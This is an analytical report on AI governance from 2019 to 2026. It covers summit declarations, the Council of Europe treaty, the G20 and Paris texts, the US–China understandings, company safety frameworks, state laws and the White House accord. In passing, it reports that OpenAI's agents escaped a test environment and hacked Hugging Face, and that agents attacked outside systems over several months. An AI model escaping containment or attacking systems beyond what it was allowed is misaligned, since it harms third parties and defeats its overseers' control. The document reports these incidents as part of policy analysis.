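Governments have been signing AI declarations since 2019, so even the oldest has had only seven years to harden. The successful case histories took a median of about 23 years. It is too early to call any of the declarations a failure, but the direction they are moving in is already visible. The table rates the main texts on obligation, precision and delegation. The ratings are judgments based on the published wording or, for the Shenzhen understanding, on officials' statements about it.

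| Text | Participants | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | 42 countries | None | Low | Low: a committee follows up |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7, for use by developers | None | Moderate | Low: OECD publishes company reports |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Low | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | None | Low, with a promise of thresholds | None |
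| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Open to all regions | High once in force, weaker for companies | Low | Low: regular conference |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries | None | Low | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None | Low | None |
| G20 Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 | None | Low | None, and advice against new regulators |
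| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | Low | None, but a request to explore an institution |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Six countries, with companies and civil society groups | None | Low to moderate | Low: shared evaluation work |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | None | Low | None |

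Only the Council of Europe convention creates legal duties. The non-binding texts have become somewhat more precise and delegated slightly more authority since 2019, though not steadily.

### From the OECD to New Delhi

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted five general principles, including that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. In 2024 it added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. The principles are part of a recommendation, which creates no legal duty, but drafters of binding law have borrowed from it. The definitions of an AI system in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention closely follow the OECD's. The drafters of the torture convention reused wording from the 1975 declaration in the same way, but the drafters of the AI laws took a definition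 rather than a limit on what anyone may do.

The G7's Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI. It is more precise than the OECD principles because it names risks to test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, though it sets no limit on acceptable risk. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire that companies fill in about their own practices. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers. Nobody verifies the answers, and a company that doesn't respond faces no penalty. In the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speaker for Norway said that principles are only decoration unless they are implemented.

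Two days after the G7 published the code, governments met at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories promised only to study the risks and meet again, but Britain and the United States also set up government institutes to test models. The participants also backed an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

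Ministers came closest to a precise commitment at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to propose, in time for the next summit in Paris, thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards. China did not sign the statement. Companies made their own safety commitments at the Seoul summit. In a separate text, leaders of ten countries and the EU supported cooperation between testing institutes, which formed an international network that November.

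The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a declaration endorsing open, inclusive and ethical AI, but no thresholds. Sixty-one countries signed it, including China, Germany and India, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned that regulation could stop developers from taking the risks that a new industrial revolution would require.

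The United States rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also supported a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which they specified would be voluntary and non-binding.

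Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, support grew from 28 countries to more than 80, while the promises about frontier models became vaguer. Both the broader membership and a change in agenda may explain the weaker promises. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi wanted to discuss investment and access, which matter more to most countries than the safety of models they do not build. A small summit with the same agenda might have produced equally vague promises.

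### A binding treaty that leaves most training out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote a treaty instead of a declaration. Governments have been able to sign its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law since September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, and Canada and Japan signed in early 2025.

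A party to the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights and does not undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. It must give people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected a way to complain and obtain a remedy. It must have a procedure for assessing and reducing risks before and during use, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. The convention leaves each party to work out most of the details.

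These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, a party must declare when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The second option was a compromise with governments, including the American one, that did not want the treaty to regulate private business. A party must still address the risks from private companies, but it largely decides which measures are enough.

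The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would therefore fall outside it. If a model under test broke into a hospital's computers, one could argue that the testing exception brought the test under the convention, but the convention has no court to settle the dispute.

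A Conference of the Parties will meet to discuss problems, exchange information and recommend how to interpret the text. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation, and the conference cannot impose penalties. On paper, these provisions still go further than those of the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, and they provide the same kind of regular meeting at which parties could negotiate stricter rules.

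But the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, it had well over a dozen signatures and no ratifications. The EU is to join on behalf of its 27 members but is not a Council of Europe member, so the three will probably have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. It would take effect three to four months after the fifth ratification.

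The convention shows that governments can agree on a binding AI treaty fairly quickly, since formal negotiations took about two years. They did so by leaving out military use and most AI development, and by letting each party choose how to deal with companies. The convention is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept binding limits on training AI.

### What the UN panel and dialogue may not do

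In September 2024 the UN's members agreed on the non-binding Global Digital Compact, in which they called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

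The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. It has no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, lets governments and others exchange views. It ends with a summary by its two chairs, so it cannot adopt rules or decide whether anyone has broken them.

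The panel can still influence how governments see the problem. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to a United Nations timeline. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel published a brief on safety and the loss of human control in September, and that Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged frontier developers to share their expertise with the panel. Similar assessments mattered in the ozone regime because the treaty required the parties to use them when considering stricter limits. No AI treaty yet requires governments to use the panel's findings in this way.

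### Two texts in the same month

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers adopted the Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina. A White House official had said beforehand that Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The agreed text is non-binding. It advises governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new AI regulators and consider what is lost when useful products are delayed, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. All members, including China and Russia, supported it. The version quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* includes the usual qualifier that governments should rely on existing sector rules only "where appropriate".

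The European Commission had reservations. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, supported innovation but pointed to recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The best-known attack came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software.

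The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models took a different direction less than three weeks later. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* counts 22 states as supporters, but the launch list that Finland's president published contains 22 people, who represent 20 countries. Two of them are Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. France, Britain, Italy, Poland, the United States and China are not on the list. President Macron separately called for an international AI organisation in late September, during a visit by Pope Leo XIV, according to Taralej's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*.

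Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20 and also signed the Call. In the Carolina Principles they advised against new regulators, and in the Call they asked only to "explore" an international institution, so their positions do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a government that opposes the institution can now cite the Principles against it. Shaffer and Pollack describe how states use one nonbinding text to weaken another. The Principles will carry more weight if G20 leaders adopt them at their summit near Miami in December.

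The Call's two sponsors have given more detail about the institution than the text contains. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers such an agency within the UN, but he told Politico, according to DCNews, that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take up the issue, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

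Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take too long, leaving companies to carry on as before for years. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws on AI and computer hacking now, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The case histories support him on timing. But prosecutors can act only against companies within their jurisdiction, and his plan depends on the American government, which opposes strict rules.

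### The Paris Declaration

The French government hosted the next attempt on 9 November 2026. Leaders of nine countries, including France, took part, which may be why some accounts give nine signatories. Canada's prime minister's office named six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not listed. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also attended, but the United States did not sign.

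This text is more specific than the Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warning and reporting of serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm across borders.

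In the official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe "tangible and immediate results" as urgent in several areas, including verification. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué set no timetable and provided for no sanctions. The signatories agreed only to study the idea of a special mechanism for international cooperation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. If they do, a shared repository might show that a model passed one institute's test and failed another's without anyone being able to say which result counts.

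The companies' signatures partly make up for the American government's absence, because the companies control the models and can give evaluators access without a treaty. They can also withdraw that access. No Chinese developer is on the list.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have done little of their work on frontier AI in these groups. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government accepted any form of inspection. The White House announced the agreement, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*.

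The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior American and Chinese officials met again on 20 September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement, China called the latter simply an AI dialogue.

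The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, or to ask for help stopping it. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either country trains or deploys. Under the Helsinki Final Act, states promised to announce large military manoeuvres, so an observer who saw an unannounced one could show that a state had broken its promise. An incident channel would allow a similar check only if the two governments agreed on which incidents they must report and how soon.

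Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said at a press conference that the two countries would introduce "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but the accounts of his remarks include no specific measures.

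It is unclear how much China agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary made the same general point and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

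The new understanding therefore covers far more than the nuclear pledge of 2024, but rests on weaker evidence, since only one side has described it. It is also less precise, because it is fairly clear, at least in principle, whether a person authorised a nuclear launch. In ordinary operations, a commander might approve a whole campaign and let software choose each target, or might confirm every strike. Officials have not said which of these counts as human involvement, or what makes an operation "major". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors could not easily check such a rule, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets.

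### What the two governments say they want

American officials object mainly to international bodies with authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by such bodies to assert centralised control. Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He and his officials cite growth and the race with China. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent called American labs the best defence against Chinese models, which he described as dangerous.

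But Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. So the American government seems willing to discuss limited rules directly with China, while it resists an agency in which many countries would have a say. In the early nuclear talks, the two superpowers similarly negotiated the main limits between themselves.

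China officially holds that the UN should lead on AI governance and that all countries have an equal right to develop the technology. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American controls on chip exports. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China also supports human control of AI in general terms, and it backed the texts from Bletchley, Paris in 2025, New Delhi and North Carolina.

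Chinese distrust of American safety proposals is just as clear. Shortly before the G20 ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China access to its most powerful models, according to Business Standard. American policy partly supports this suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

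The United States and China both say they want AI under human control, but they disagree about who should have the most advanced models. A compute threshold would directly affect who has them, so China would have a reason to refuse one that froze the current ranking, and the United States would have a reason to refuse one that let China catch up. Fearon would expect a long dispute over this kind of question.

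### Which functions governments have added

Monitoring has advanced the most since 2023. Companies now report on their practices through the OECD, and the international scientific report and the UN panel collect evidence on risks. If the Paris signatories keep their promises, governments will also share more test results and reports of serious incidents. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a notification channel. All of this depends on what companies and governments choose to disclose.

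The testing institutes are a first step towards verification. Their staff can examine models themselves, and their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run joint tests to compare methods. As with the monitoring stations for the complete test ban, governments have built some of the technical capacity before any binding rule exists. But a seismic station can detect an explosion in a country that wants to hide it, while an institute can usually examine only the models that a developer hands over. It also has no international limit to test against, because the thresholds promised in Seoul were never set.

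No international body can judge whether a state or company has broken one of the non-binding texts. Once the Council of Europe's convention is in force, its conference could discuss a party's conduct, but most frontier training would be outside the convention's scope.

Governments have not agreed on any response to a breach either. The strongest measures so far have come from the United States acting alone. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that in June 2026 Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for approved countries or companies. Such a scheme could later support enforcement, because members would risk losing access if they broke a safety rule. But the leaders discussed it as a way to get access to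 the models for cyber defence, and did not tie membership to limits on training or deployment.

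## How AI companies' safety pledges have entered national law

Governments' own AI declarations have become only slightly more binding since 2019, but one promise by AI companies, to publish a safety framework and follow it, became law in California within 16 months of being made. In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of capability requires stronger safeguards, and what it will do if it can't provide them.

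### The promise made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, while governments negotiated their own statements, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments gave nobody the power to check or penalise a company.

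METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that signed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect.

### What became mandatory

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce risks. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

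California's SB 53 is closer to the Seoul promise because it makes large developers publish the framework itself. They must also comply with it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban, cuts the penalties and largely follows California's law, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach.

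| | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies that signed | Publish and follow a framework | None | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, with a framework as one way to comply | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
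| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Publish and follow a framework | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the highest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue. A state could find several violations at once, and a public lawsuit would also hurt the company's reputation, but the fine alone would seldom outweigh the profit from releasing a model early.

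Of the three laws in the table, only the EU's clearly provides for all four functions of enforcement. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, decide whether the developer has complied, and impose a fine or order the model off the European market. California's SB 53 relies mostly on reports from companies and their employees. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

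The state laws also omit the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. They require a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but they do not set a level of risk at which the developer must stop. The European code allows signatories to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, though each company proposes its own criteria.

### Influence or resemblance

A law can resemble an earlier pledge without having been caused by it. Negotiators settled the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul commitments, and EU ministers gave final approval on the day the companies signed. The Act's duty to assess serious risks therefore cannot have come from Seoul. The commitments could have influenced the code of practice, because independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025 after consulting AI companies, some of which already had frameworks.

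The evidence that companies' pledges have entered law is better for California. Legislators noted in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did. New York Governor Kathy Hochul said that her state's act built on California's.

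But this shows the influence of company practice more than of the Seoul text. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so the summit spread an existing practice. California might have passed a similar law without the summit. The summit probably helped by leading more companies to write frameworks, which made it harder for them to argue that requiring one by law was impractical.

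California and New York could act this quickly mainly because they did not need the consent of foreign governments. Their speed is therefore weak evidence of how soon a treaty could follow.

### How well companies kept their pledges

AI companies had made similar commitments before Seoul. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven companies made safety commitments in July 2023 and eight more in September. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release and protect the weights from theft.

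In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

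These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would get no points. The scores show that outsiders could not verify compliance with many of the commitments, but not how often companies broke them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, rated the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most frameworks did not specify how much risk the company would tolerate or when it would pause development, although the Seoul commitments had asked for thresholds. A column in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), says that nine of the twelve leading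 companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark.

SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the pledge, so a company can score low without breaking it. The two studies suggest that companies usually did something to honour their pledges, and that vaguer pledges had less effect.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on a framework's wording even after it becomes enforceable. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by leaving out safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A regulator that relies on such frameworks has to judge a company by standards the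 company wrote and can revise.

### A pledge to pause

In its first framework, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe enough, and to resume only when it could. It replaced the framework in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

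Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It said that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It had hoped its example would lead to similar rules for everyone, but governments had become more interested in competitiveness. It also said that the science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards. It replaced the old promise with public safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

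This is roughly what the enforcement school would predict. The promise was easy to keep while Anthropic could meet its own conditions, and the company dropped it when keeping it threatened to become hard. Anthropic had itself warned, when it endorsed SB 53 five months earlier, that without such a law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. But it changed the promise openly, and its argument that pausing alone could do harm is not obviously wrong. A promise that applied only if rivals made the same one might have lasted longer.

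Companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The decision followed months of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, so the company also had its reputation and possible lawsuits to consider.

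SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but it would not have prevented the change. The law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it also lets them weaken those frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change.

### The White House accord

The federal government has stayed with voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it describes four layers of control:

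- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the response.

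The first layer also covers training, so it addresses the gap left by rules on public release. But a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) found the text remarkably noncommittal. CFIUS can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former official notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would delete both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a statement. The word "will" appears only in the companies' commitment to meet regularly to set standards.

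The text is a little firmer than this suggests. A later sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), reads "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord still does poorly on the CFIUS test. An external auditor could verify some of what a company does, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may do the audit or what counts as independence. A firm could approve controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the gap is real. The public could not easily monitor compliance because, as PYMNTS observed, companies don't have to publish the audit results. The accord also can't be enforced, since it sets no penalty for a breach.

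The accord may also have changed little. Companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord again raised the question of who checks the companies. When the first seven made their commitments in 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that the text called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

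The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a step towards self-regulation that existing law might support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. The argument has some force, because FTC enforcement would give a voluntary text legal consequences without a new statute. But the FTC would first have to show what the company had promised, and the accord leaves terms such as "robust internal controls" undefined.

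Courts might also use the accord. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. A developer without an external auditor could then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

### From "should" to a date

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The FTC's chairman could therefore both help oversee the accord and decide whether to punish a breach of it. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the force adopted its charter later that month. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility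 Accord* (2026).

Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) gives the White House's account:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
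| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Independent board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Within about two months, the accord became precise enough that anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but its legal force did not change. The companies will still choose their own auditors and, it seems, their own minimum standards. The wording is weakest on the compliance review, which the companies only "will aim" to hold by the deadline.

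### Two American precedents

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Whether that happens may depend on how the government can pressure companies. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two earlier voluntary US frameworks.

The first is the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Obama ordered it in 2013, and NIST published it as voluntary guidance a year later. The law already required each federal agency to manage its computer security, have an official responsible for it, and undergo a yearly audit. In 2016 the government reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five main functions without needing a new law. In 2017 an executive order made the framework mandatory for agencies. They had 90 days to report how they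 were using it, and the budget office could cut their computing funds if they did badly.

Procurement rules put the same pressure on government contractors, and other companies adopted the framework as a common standard. Ohio, Utah and several other states then gave companies with suitable security programmes a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches. But the framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

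The second is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012, a set of seven principles that the Obama administration said it wanted to turn into law. The administration's 2015 draft bill would have let the FTC enforce them. Companies called the draft a burden on innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. The bill found no sponsor in Congress and was never introduced.

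Liu attributes the different outcomes to the executive branch's existing control over agencies' budgets and contracts. It wasn't Facebook's customer and did not fund Google, so the privacy principles needed a new law. The comparison is useful because both frameworks began as voluntary texts under the same president, at almost the same time. But they also differed in who had to pay. Agencies could not lobby against the cybersecurity rules as freely as companies could against the privacy bill, whose costs would have fallen on much of the economy. Two cases are too few to tell whether this difference or the executive branch's control over funding mattered more.

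Liu argues that AI is more like cybersecurity, since the federal government buys a lot of it and companies value the contracts for the reputation they bring. The government could, for example, buy only from developers whose external auditor meets a federal standard. This would give Desai's missing definition some force without a vote in Congress. It would work less well as a limit on training, because a developer with large private sales might give up the contracts if the condition delayed its best model, and a later president could cancel the rule as easily as this one had made it.

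### Where national law stops

A government must also be willing to use its power over developers. Most of the leading developers are American, so Washington could regulate them more directly than any other government, but it has so far chosen not to. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test frontier models up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners. As Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

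The US federal government may also weaken existing state AI laws. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a new Justice Department group will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The group will also take over the work of an earlier task force that the attorney general set up to challenge state AI laws in court. If a challenge succeeded or Congress overrode the states, publishing and following a safety framework could become voluntary again in the United States, where the requirement matters most.

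Foreign governments can enforce rules on American developers only through their own markets. The EU can fine a company that offers a model to Europeans, but the company can avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping the model out of Europe. A bigger market would make that choice more expensive. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join the EU in requiring testing and independent audits for access to their markets. This could influence any developer that wants to sell there, but these countries would have little influence over a Chinese or American model that the developer or its government kept for its own use.

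## Technical studies: whether limits on training and deployment can be verified

No government can yet independently check how much computation a developer used to train a model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American and European compute thresholds have relied on developers' own figures.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. It predicts only limited verification even then for AI-enabled weapons, the subject of the Shenzhen understanding. Its optimistic conclusions rest on engineering arguments, since most of the equipment has never operated at the necessary scale.

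Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, were also cautious in November 2026. They examined how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims and discussed checking them through oversight, proof and infrastructure. They wrote that some of these methods were more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept would take more research and testing.

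### What inspectors need to see and what others want to hide

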